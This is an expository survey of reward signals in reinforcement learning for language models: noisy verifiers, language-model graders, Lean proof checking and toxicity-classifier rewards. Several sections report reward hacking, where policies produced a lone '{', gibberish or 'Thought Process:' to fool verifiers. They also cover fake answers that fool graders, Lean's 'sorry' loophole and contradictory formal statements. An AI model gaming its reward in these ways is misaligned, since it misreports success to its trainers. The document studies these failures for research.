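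The effect on training also depends on whether false acceptances or false rejections are more common, which $r-f$ does not show. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes training on programming problems in which each verdict had an independent chance of being reversed. At the same $r-f$ of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. False acceptances are especially harmful on hard problems, where few answers are correct. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a verifier with a recall of 0.86 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 accepts about 17 correct answers and 10 wrong ones in every 1,000 attempts, so more than a third of the answers reinforced are wrong.

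### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know $r$ and $f$, they can use the formula in reverse. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections. The backward correction replaces the verdict $R$ with

$$\hat R=\frac{R-f}{r-f}.$$

With $r=0.8$ and $f=0.1$, an accepted answer receives 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A correct answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0, as with a perfect verifier. When $r-f$ is small, however, dividing by it produces very large rewards and makes training unstable.

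The forward correction, which needs only $r$, multiplies the gradient for an accepted output by $1-r$ and the gradient for a rejected output by $-r$, here 0.2 and −0.8. For a correct answer, the average multiplier is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, so false rejections do no harm on average. For a wrong answer, it is $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

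Standard GRPO would cancel both corrections, because its normalised advantages don't depend on which two reward values the developer chose. Cai and colleagues therefore bypassed the normalisation. Their corrected runs also compute advantages differently from the uncorrected ones, so part of any gain may come from that change rather than from the corrections.

To estimate $r$ during training, TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, re-examined a sample of the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Across four models, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher with the forward correction than with the rules alone. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average was 43.1 with the correction and 41.1 without it.

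*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticises such corrections for assuming that errors are independent and that developers can estimate their rates accurately. A rule-based verifier is deterministic, so the same answer always receives the same verdict. Cai and colleagues tested their method on similar errors, which were also fixed for each output. They accepted 20% of wrong answers, rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats, and rejected 45% of correct answers in riskier formats such as decimals. Without correction, training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6, although $r-f$ was positive for every format, in which case the formula predicts only slower learning. The forward correction raised the score to 31.9. This is a good result for one small model, but Cai and colleagues had designed the errors themselves,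 whereas a developer with a real verifier has to discover which answers it mishandles.

### Errors with a pattern

The damage from a consistent error depends on how the policy can adapt to it. If a verifier always rejects 45° where the reference is π/4, the policy can learn to write π/4. This wastes some training and leaves the model with a preference for radians, but it doesn't harm the model's mathematics.

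If the parser can't read the reference answer, the verifier rejects every correct answer, however the policy writes it. All eight outputs in the group then get zero reward, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that false verdicts cluster in this way, with a correlation of 0.53 among eight outputs for the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. A recall of 94% can therefore mean that training loses all the signal from a few problems instead of a little from each one. More training on the same data won't recover that signal. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an optimistic study of programming tasks, injects new errors each time a prompt returns and acknowledges that its experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

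A wrong reference answer is worse, since it rewards a mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive* examines this case with references taken from a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the score on MATH-500 fell as the share of such references grew, and was 9.0 points lower when wrong references had replaced all the correct ones. However, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct answers that the original references or the equivalence check had missed.

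The greatest danger comes from wrong answers that the verifier accepts and the policy can easily produce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, tested this on controlled arithmetic tasks. With a sound verifier, the model solved 85.6% of the problems. When the verifier also accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted any output that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger word that the verifier accepted only half the time had no such effect. The outcome depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it before training, and the verifier's initial error rate alone did not fully explain it.

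It also matters whether the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. In a toy experiment on single-digit multiplication, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) holds the false-positive rate fixed and varies how many prompts share an accepted wrong answer. When more prompts share it, learning on the other prompts suppresses it less. By this reasoning, Xin's off-by-one error is fairly contained, because 10,001 earns no reward on most problems, while a string that the verifier accepts for any question is much more dangerous.

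### Language models as verifiers

A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a rule for it, but on its own it is a poor replacement for the rules. Gupta and Joshi quote Cai and colleagues' error rates on MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The formula's $r-f$ was about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. When Cai and colleagues trained on a language model's verdicts alone, all four policies scored lower on average than with rules, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 29.6 instead of 41.1.

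Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which rules check each answer first and a language model re-examines only those that the rules reject. Using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the language model raised recall on the DeepScaleR answers from 93.5% to 96.8% but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using eight outputs per prompt. The table gives the scores of the best checkpoint from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

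| Verifier during training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With untrained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | – | – |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the hybrid verifier with the untrained model raised the score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The gap did not close with further training, as one would expect if the rules make some problems permanently unusable for training. General-verifier, an openly available model fine-tuned to check answers, helped most on the science questions, where Math-Verify's recall was only 47%.

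Cai and colleagues' results are less favourable. They also had a language model, TinyV, recheck answers that the rules had rejected. Without their correction, adding TinyV lowered the average score of three of the four policies, for instance from 41.1 to 39.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A second stage can help only if the correct answers it recovers outweigh the wrong ones it accepts, and that balance may differ between models.

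Fine-tuning made the second-stage verifier more accurate, but the policy still learned to exploit it. Huang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. To check for exploitation, they also had GPT-4o judge a sample of 1,000 outputs at each checkpoint, and called the result the oracle reward. After about 450 iterations, the verifier's reward surged while the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a lone symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier marked these as correct. The 55.6 in the table comes from the best checkpoint, which preceded the collapse.

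The test on fixed answers could not have revealed this weakness, because those answers were attempts to solve the problems. The hybrid design gives little protection because, after Math-Verify correctly rejects "{", it passes the rejected answer to the language model to check again.

Huang and colleagues next tried 13 kinds of fake answer on several verifiers, using 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the fakes made of empty symbols, up from 23.6% before fine-tuning. Another kind of fake, which they call "answer explanation", fooled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 77.9% of the time. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 12.0% of the fakes on average, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2%.

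The verifier behind the best result on DeepScaleR was therefore vulnerable too, although its run showed no sign of hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If they are right, the same verifier could fail with a stronger policy or a longer run. Gupta and Joshi describe such failures elsewhere. With one language model as judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

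All the verifiers that failed badly in these tests are generative. They write out reasoning before giving a verdict, and a fake answer can steer that reasoning. A discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly. One such verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six main kinds of fake. When Huang and colleagues used it as the second stage in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME was still rising near the end and reached 21.7, compared with 20.4 for the best of the other DeepScaleR runs. This shows that a model-based verifier can withstand training with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Evidence from stronger policies is scarce. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They cite one verifier, working without a reference answer, whose rejection rate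 for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing them became stronger.

### Answers more complex than a number

Most of these results concern problems with short answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, March 2026) introduced the Principia Collection, 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Rule-based verifiers fail on such answers for trivial reasons. Math-Verify failed to match $-4n\mathrm{i}$ with $-4in$, where the reference sets the imaginary unit in upright type and the model does not. It also failed to match two infinite products that differed only in using $n$ or $m$ as the index.

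Aggarwal and colleagues collected answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model gave opposite verdicts, and kept the 168 on which two human annotators agreed. Math-Verify judged 5.95% of these correctly and o3 judged 94.05% correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, agreed with the annotators on 95.24%. These figures don't measure how often Math-Verify errs on ordinary answers, because the set contains only answers that it or o3 misjudged. But the claim that rules almost never accept a wrong answer needs qualifying, because the published precision and recall imply that 88 of Math-Verify's 158 mistakes were false acceptances.

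The verifier's effect on training depended on the problems. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 13.31 across their benchmarks before training. After training on DeepScaleR, where many answers are numbers, it averaged 28.67 with Math-Verify, 29.93 with general-verifier and 30.45 with GPT-OSS-120B. After training on the Principia Collection, it averaged 16.30, 9.54 and 31.80 with the same three verifiers. The weaker verifiers even harmed numerical work, as the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5 before training to 5.52 with Math-Verify and 0.42 with general-verifier.

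Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. In their own results, however, the kind of imperfection seems to matter more than the amount. On the 168 disputed answers, general-verifier agreed with the annotators 82.74% of the time, far more often than Math-Verify, but it produced the worse policy. It had also worked well for Huang and colleagues, who placed it behind a rule-based check and used mostly shorter answers. But in Huang and colleagues' tests with fake answers, it accepted 28.5% of the "answer explanation" kind. A policy that finishes below its starting point may have learned to exploit such errors, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

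The success of GPT-OSS-120B calls for similar caution, because the same model wrote the problems and supplied the reference answers by majority vote over eight attempts. A policy trained on its verdicts might only have learned to match its answers. But the policy's score also rose from 12.5 to 22.71 on the 2024 AIME, where the reference answers come from the competition's organisers.

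## What does checking the final answer leave unchecked in mathematics?

A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't examine the reasoning, so it can reward an invalid method. For example, 16/64 can be reduced to 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, or by crossing out the 6 in both numbers. Crossing out digits is not a valid method, since it also turns 16/62, which is about 0.26, into 1/2. A verifier with a reference answer of 1/4 gives both solutions the full reward. This isn't a comparison error of the kind described in the previous section, because the answer is correct.

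### How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

Measuring how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning requires someone to read the solutions. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 204 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning, and three of them in turn reviewed each mark. On the 146 problems that asked for an answer rather than a proof, 80.1% of the answers were correct, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. About half of the 117 correct answers therefore came with flawed reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models gave 13 correct answers but no sound solutions.

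Under the strict marking, a model's solution failed if it generalized from a pattern in the first few cases without justifying that step. An olympiad jury would also deduct points for this, but it is a milder fault than a false statement.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted false claims as errors, but not missing justifications. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. Experts find it hard to agree on such errors, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases. Guo and colleagues used different models, a different subject and a different standard for errors, so the lower figure here doesn't show how much models have improved.

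Multiple-choice questions make it easier to reach the right answer without deriving it. Aggarwal and colleagues describe how Qwen3-235B solved a group theory problem by working backwards from the options. Without the options, it made false assumptions and reached a wrong answer. Across a set of such problems, removing the options lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 69.33% to 55.58%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 69.10% to 62.90%. Some of this drop is expected because producing an answer is harder than choosing one.

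The written reasoning may also play no part in producing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning at successive points and making the model answer immediately. If its final answer is as likely after a few words as after the full text, the rest of the text made no difference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small algorithms, with rule-based rewards for the answer. The measured influence of the reasoning fell during training on 19 of the tasks. Where influence ended up very low, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well. Influence rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. When they added their measures to the reward, the reasoning regained its influence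 without loss of accuracy.

### Does rewarding answers also reward sound reasoning?

There is an argument that it does, on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assume that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let $s$ be the share of outputs with sound reasoning, $a$ the probability that such an output has the right answer, and $b$ the same probability for unsound reasoning. The average reward is $\mu=sa+(1-s)b$. In GRPO with a large group, the expected advantages are

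$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{unsound: }\frac{-s(a-b)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, the first is positive and the second negative. With $s=0.4$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, they are about 0.72 and −0.48, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

The theorem, however, treats all unsound reasoning as one class. Suppose that one unsound habit, such as guessing a general formula from a few cases, gives the right answer 80% of the time. The average reward in the same example is 0.54, so this habit has an expected advantage of about 0.52. Training makes it more common, even while unsound reasoning as a whole becomes rarer. Training reinforces any method that succeeds more often than the policy's current average, whether or not the method is valid.

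In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, inspect the solutions with correct answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of these solutions still had flawed reasoning. This is compatible with the theorem. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%, sound solutions grow from 28% to 42% of all outputs, while flawed solutions with right answers grow from 12% to 18%. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a less favourable result on problems that include images. RLVR raised answer accuracy, but the share of outputs that combined a right answer with consistent reasoning did not change.

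Wen and colleagues compared a model trained with RLVR to an untrained one, counting a solution only if its final answer was correct and a language model approved its reasoning. The trained model solved more problems, even when both had 1,024 attempts at each. When only the final answer is checked, an untrained model given enough attempts solves as many problems as a trained one, which had led other researchers to conclude that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's correct answers were lucky.

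This evidence depends on the judge, which Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*. They took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 90% of the originals and 92% of the altered copies. Two stronger judges were no better at distinguishing them. An altered number may be only a minor error if later steps don't use it, so the test does not show that judges miss every kind of bad reasoning, but it does weaken the claim that Wen and colleagues' judge had separated sound solutions from those that reached the right answer by luck. Requiring approval from one of the stronger judges lowered the scores of older models by 19.7 points on average, compared with 4.1 for current ones.

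Judging the reasoning can still improve training. When Ding and colleagues treated flawed solutions with right answers as if they were wrong, the policy improved more slowly at first and then did better on the 2024 AIME. Their final method is gentler, giving a sound solution 1, a flawed solution with the right answer 0, and a wrong answer −1. Early in training, a group of eight attempts might contain two sound solutions, one flawed one and five wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.375, so the flawed solution has a positive advantage and training reinforces it. Later, a group might contain five sound solutions, one flawed one and two wrong answers. The mean is then 0.375, so the flawed solution has a negative advantage under the same rewards.

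To make this practical, Ding and colleagues trained a detector with 4 billion parameters on labels from Qwen3-32B, so the detector may miss the same errors as the larger model. Telling a judge the correct answer doesn't seem to help it find errors in solutions that reach the right answer, which are the errors an answer checker misses. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges the correct answer, the judges found 30 percentage points more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence of improvement on flawed solutions with right answers.

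### What a stored answer cannot settle

A verifier that only compares final answers can't grade a problem like "Prove that there are infinitely many primes", because the problem already states the conclusion. The task is to write the argument, and one false step can invalidate it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people marked 200 solutions to hard problems step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

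Problems that nobody has solved have no reference answer either. Occasionally the solution can be checked directly, as with the integrals discussed earlier. In a lecture in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) recounts that the Claude Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions in July 2026. Under the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant is a non-zero constant. A computer algebra system can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. A claim that something holds in every case usually can't be checked so easily.

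Reference answers may be wrong, and those for hard problems seem especially prone to error. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Mellgren and colleagues had found a far smaller share of wrong answers when they checked school problems with Prolog. Other physics questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. A policy trained on that question would lose its reward if it assumed one million.

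A model also has to turn a word problem into mathematics before it can calculate. Yang (2026) points out in *What Outcome RL Buys* that careful algebra cannot repair a wrong setup. Given enough room to finish, the models he compared got 85% to 91% of their solutions right on MATH-500, but only 21% to 56% on physics problems, where they first had to choose the governing principle. The physics problems may also have been harder in other ways. A wrong setup usually produces a wrong number, which a verifier will reject. But if two boxes hold two apples each, a policy that adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them also gets 4, and the verifier accepts it. A solver cannot catch this error, because it solves whatever equation it receives.

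### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker examines every step instead of the final answer. Mathematicians most often use Lean, a programming language for writing both theorems and proofs. Leonardo de Moura launched it in 2013, and its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

1. A person or a model writes the claim as a formal statement: `theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)`. It says that for natural numbers $m$ and $n$, if both are even, then so is $m+n$.
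2. The policy writes a candidate proof in Lean. Since $m$ is even, it equals $a+a$ for some $a$, and likewise $n$ equals $b+b$. The sum is therefore $(a+b)+(a+b)$, which is even. For routine steps, the policy can call tactics, which are programs that search for a short argument.
3. Lean expands the candidate into a complete proof that spells out every inference, including those that the tactics found.
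4. The kernel, a small program that contains only the basic rules of Lean's logic, checks each inference against those rules.
5. If every inference passes, Lean accepts the proof and the training code gives a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0.

This design limits how much software people have to trust. Tactics are long and may contain bugs, but the kernel rejects any invalid argument that a faulty tactic produces. Lean would accept that the fraction 16/64 equals 1/4, but it would never accept a general rule for crossing out digits, because that rule is false.

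Training code that uses Lean must still reject incomplete proofs and proofs that introduce their own axioms. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and issues only a warning. If developers rewarded every file that Lean processes without an error, a policy could earn full reward by writing only `sorry`.

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof on this loop, using reinforcement learning to strengthen the choices that led to accepted proofs. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some of the proofs took days to find, whereas contestants have nine hours. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released by DeepSeek in 2025, was trained using GRPO with rewards from the same kind of check. With thousands of attempts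 per problem, it proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school and competition problems in formal language.

### When the formal statement says something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement has the same meaning as the original problem, because the original is in ordinary language. Yang-Hui He, explaining why mathematicians trust Lean, includes the condition that the code must represent the problem faithfully.

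Small details can break that condition. Lean treats plain numbers as natural numbers by default, and dividing natural numbers discards the remainder. Lean's kernel therefore correctly accepts a proof of `16 / 62 = 1 / 2`, because both sides are 0, even though the equation is false for fractions.

A translator can also leave out a condition, or add one that contradicts another. If a statement assumes that $n$ is greater than 5 and less than 3, no such $n$ exists, and anything the statement claims about $n$ follows immediately. Developers use language models to translate existing problems because training needs far more formal problems than people can write. If the translation turns a true claim into a false one, no proof can earn a reward and the policy learns nothing from it. If the translation is too easy or contradictory, the policy gets full reward for a trivial proof. It may then learn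 to look for contradictions before attempting any mathematics, which would be reward hacking even if the kernel works perfectly. A second language model can compare each translation with the original, but it can't guarantee a correct verdict as the kernel can.

What Lean can check also depends on what people have already defined in it. Yang-Hui He notes that in January 2026 Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, still lacked the Bessel function, which physicists use constantly. Before a policy can prove anything about such a function in Lean, someone has to add a correct definition.

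### Grading proofs in ordinary language

A language model that reads proofs as a human marker does needs neither a formal statement nor a library. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model trained on this kind of grading. Part of the training produces a verifier that looks for faults in written proofs. The verifier can invent faults, so a further check, called meta-verification, examines whether the faults it reports are real. The proof writer is rewarded for the quality of its proofs and learns to find and fix its own mistakes before submitting them. As the proofs become harder to judge, DeepSeek uses more computation to verify them and turns the results into new training labels without human markers.

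A language model used as a grader has no proof kernel to check each step, and it may fill in a gap that it should report. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model derived a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule that connected them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language model graders accepted it, apparently because the conclusion was plausible and they supplied the missing rule themselves.

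Graders can also misjudge solutions when the problem itself is false. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an algebra exercise whose statement is wrong. Human markers gave 0 to solutions that claimed to prove it, but nearly every frontier model gave them 0.9 or 1.0. On another faulty problem, graders deducted points from a solution that correctly found a counterexample, because the task asked for a proof. Training a policy on these scores would push it towards claiming to prove whatever it was asked to prove. Lean would have rejected all the false proofs of the algebra exercise, since it offers no way to prove a false statement.

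Cost is a further obstacle. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes frontier models as good judges of correctness but too expensive for a large benchmark. The paper reports that three cheaper models were too inaccurate or biased towards the proofs of certain models. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which had worked well for Aggarwal and colleagues in comparing final answers, so judging a proof is evidently harder. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) considers human marks hard to replace for testing such graders, because judgements of written proofs are often subjective.

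### Results in autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, models had nearly exhausted the hardest tests that rely on final answers. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers are single exact numbers, typically at least 20 digits long, so a computer can mark them and nobody can guess them. Yang-Hui He, who helped to write the problems, recalls that scores were close to zero in April 2025 and around 10% that October. By the following summer, Claude Fable had reached about 90%, and OpenAI's most recent models scored slightly higher.

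The benchmark behind Yang-Hui He's conclusion excludes every problem whose solution is a proof, so it doesn't support his claim that AI can solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics about 90% of the time. A model could also reach a 20-digit answer by using a pattern it never proved. In a newer collection of 49 open problems, which has no stored answers, AI had solved five alone and five with people.

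Lean could by then check work on a much larger scale. According to Yang-Hui He, Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using about 14 million lines of Lean. A team under the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun the same project in 2024 and expected it to take years.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which by Yang-Hui He's count addressed 372 open problems. He writes that OpenAI had neither translated all of the work into Lean nor checked all the papers, and that mathematicians who read them found everything from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that were wrong.

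People still have to check that the statement of a formal proof matches the intended theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so anyone who knows a little Lean can confirm what those 14 million lines prove. In September, AI systems also produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean version followed. Yang-Hui He expects a committee to need more than a year to check it. The formal statement of that problem depends on definitions of a fluid's motion and of a smooth solution, and if any of them is wrong, the Lean proof could be valid but prove something else.

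## How is a toxicity score used as a reward?

Training code can turn a toxicity classifier's score into a reward with a single subtraction, even though the classifier has no proof to check and no reference answer to compare against.

### What Perspective's score means

Jigsaw developed Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. The service defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. It has also offered scores for severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks, sexually explicit language and flirtation. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, distributes a dataset of prompts with all eight scores. The training experiments described below used only the toxicity score.

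The classifier learned from comments that people had rated. Jigsaw has released some data of this kind, including about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, rated by 5,000 crowdworkers, and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the model used at the time as a convolutional network trained on a private collection of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Jigsaw's research page now lists Charformer, a multilingual model that is better at processing emoji and text that switches between languages.

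Gehman and colleagues report that the 2020 model had an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. Jigsaw also calibrated the scores so that they could be read as probabilities, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee. It fitted a curve that rescales the model's raw outputs without reversing their order, so that people would call about 80% of the comments with a score of 0.8 toxic.

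Perspective's calibration holds only for text like the comments used to make the calibration curve, and a policy's outputs are a different kind of text. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 outputs from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs, and the correlation between their judgments and its scores was 0.83 for the documents and 0.65 for the outputs. The figures for the outputs are the relevant ones for training, and they come from a GPT-2 model that had not been trained on the score.

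### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Almost all the training experiments use the prompts that Gehman and colleagues collected. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. They drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because toxic sentences are too rare for a random sample to contain many. They cut each sentence in half to get 100,000 prompts, averaging about 12 tokens. The model continues each prompt, usually for up to 20 tokens.

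For each prompt, the test code samples $K$ continuations, normally 25, and scores each one. If $s(y_{x,i})$ is the toxicity score of the $i$-th continuation of prompt $x$, and there are $N$ prompts, the first measure is the average maximum toxicity:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max_{1\le i\le K}s(y_{x,i}).$$

The second is the toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of the $K$ continuations scores 0.5 or more.

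Both measures describe a model's worst outputs. If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, their average is 0.084, but the prompt contributes 0.9 to the first measure and counts as toxic in the second. On prompts that Perspective rated as non-toxic, GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, did no better, with 0.52 and 50%.

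The results also depend heavily on $K$. If each continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation would be 53% with 25 samples and 11% with four. Studies use different values of $K$. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, uses ten samples and adds the average score of all continuations as a third measure.

### One minus the score

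The simplest reward is

$$r(x,y)=1-s(y).$$

An output with a toxicity score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.3. Under PPO, the training code assigns this reward to the last token of the output and subtracts the KL penalty at each token.

The prompt $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the reward does not depend on whether the continuation fits the prompt. A policy that continued every sentence with "and thanked everyone for coming" would receive nearly the full reward. Only the KL penalty discourages this. A mathematics reward does depend on the question, because the output is checked against that question's reference answer.

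The reward also keeps rising as the toxicity score falls, even among outputs that are already harmless. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ from the formula for the best policy raises the probability of an output that scores 0.1, relative to one that scores 0.9, by a factor of about 3,000, as intended. But it also favors an output that scores 0.04 over one that scores 0.08 by a factor of about 1.5, although few people would object to either. GRPO would magnify such differences further because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Eight harmless outputs with slightly different scores would receive advantages as large as those in a group where half the outputs were abusive.

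### Quark

PPO needs a second network for its baseline and has many settings to tune. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) proposed an algorithm that replaces the policy gradient with ordinary next-word prediction. They used it to train GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, with 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

1. The model writes a continuation for each prompt.
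2. Perspective scores the continuations. The code stores each prompt and continuation in a data pool with its reward, one minus the toxicity score.
3. The code sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into five equal parts, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token, a new symbol that it places in front of the text.
4. The model learns to predict the continuations from all five quantiles, with the reward token as part of its input. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 keeps its predictions close to the original model's.
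5. The model writes new continuations with the token for the best quantile in front. The code scores them, adds them to the pool and sorts the pool again.

Lu and colleagues repeated the sampling 16 times over 8,000 training steps. When people use the finished model, the software always supplies the best token.

The reward token lets the model learn from toxic continuations without becoming more toxic, because the model associates them with a token that nobody will use later. The standard for the best token also rises during training, because a continuation in the best fifth of the first pool may fall into a lower quantile once the model has written less toxic ones.

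Quark uses only the order of the toxicity scores. If Jigsaw squared every score, the rewards under PPO would change but Quark's quantiles would stay the same. Quark therefore needs a classifier that ranks the model's outputs sensibly, but the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities.

Lu and colleagues tested the result on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each. The table includes two methods that don't use reinforcement learning. DAPT trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text, using the original training objective. DExperts doesn't change GPT-2's weights but steers its output with two other models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert".

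| Model | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 0.428 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 0.314 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 0.218 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 0.196 | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Perplexity measures how well a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text. A value of 11 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text, but repetitive text also has low perplexity, so the last column gives the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text.

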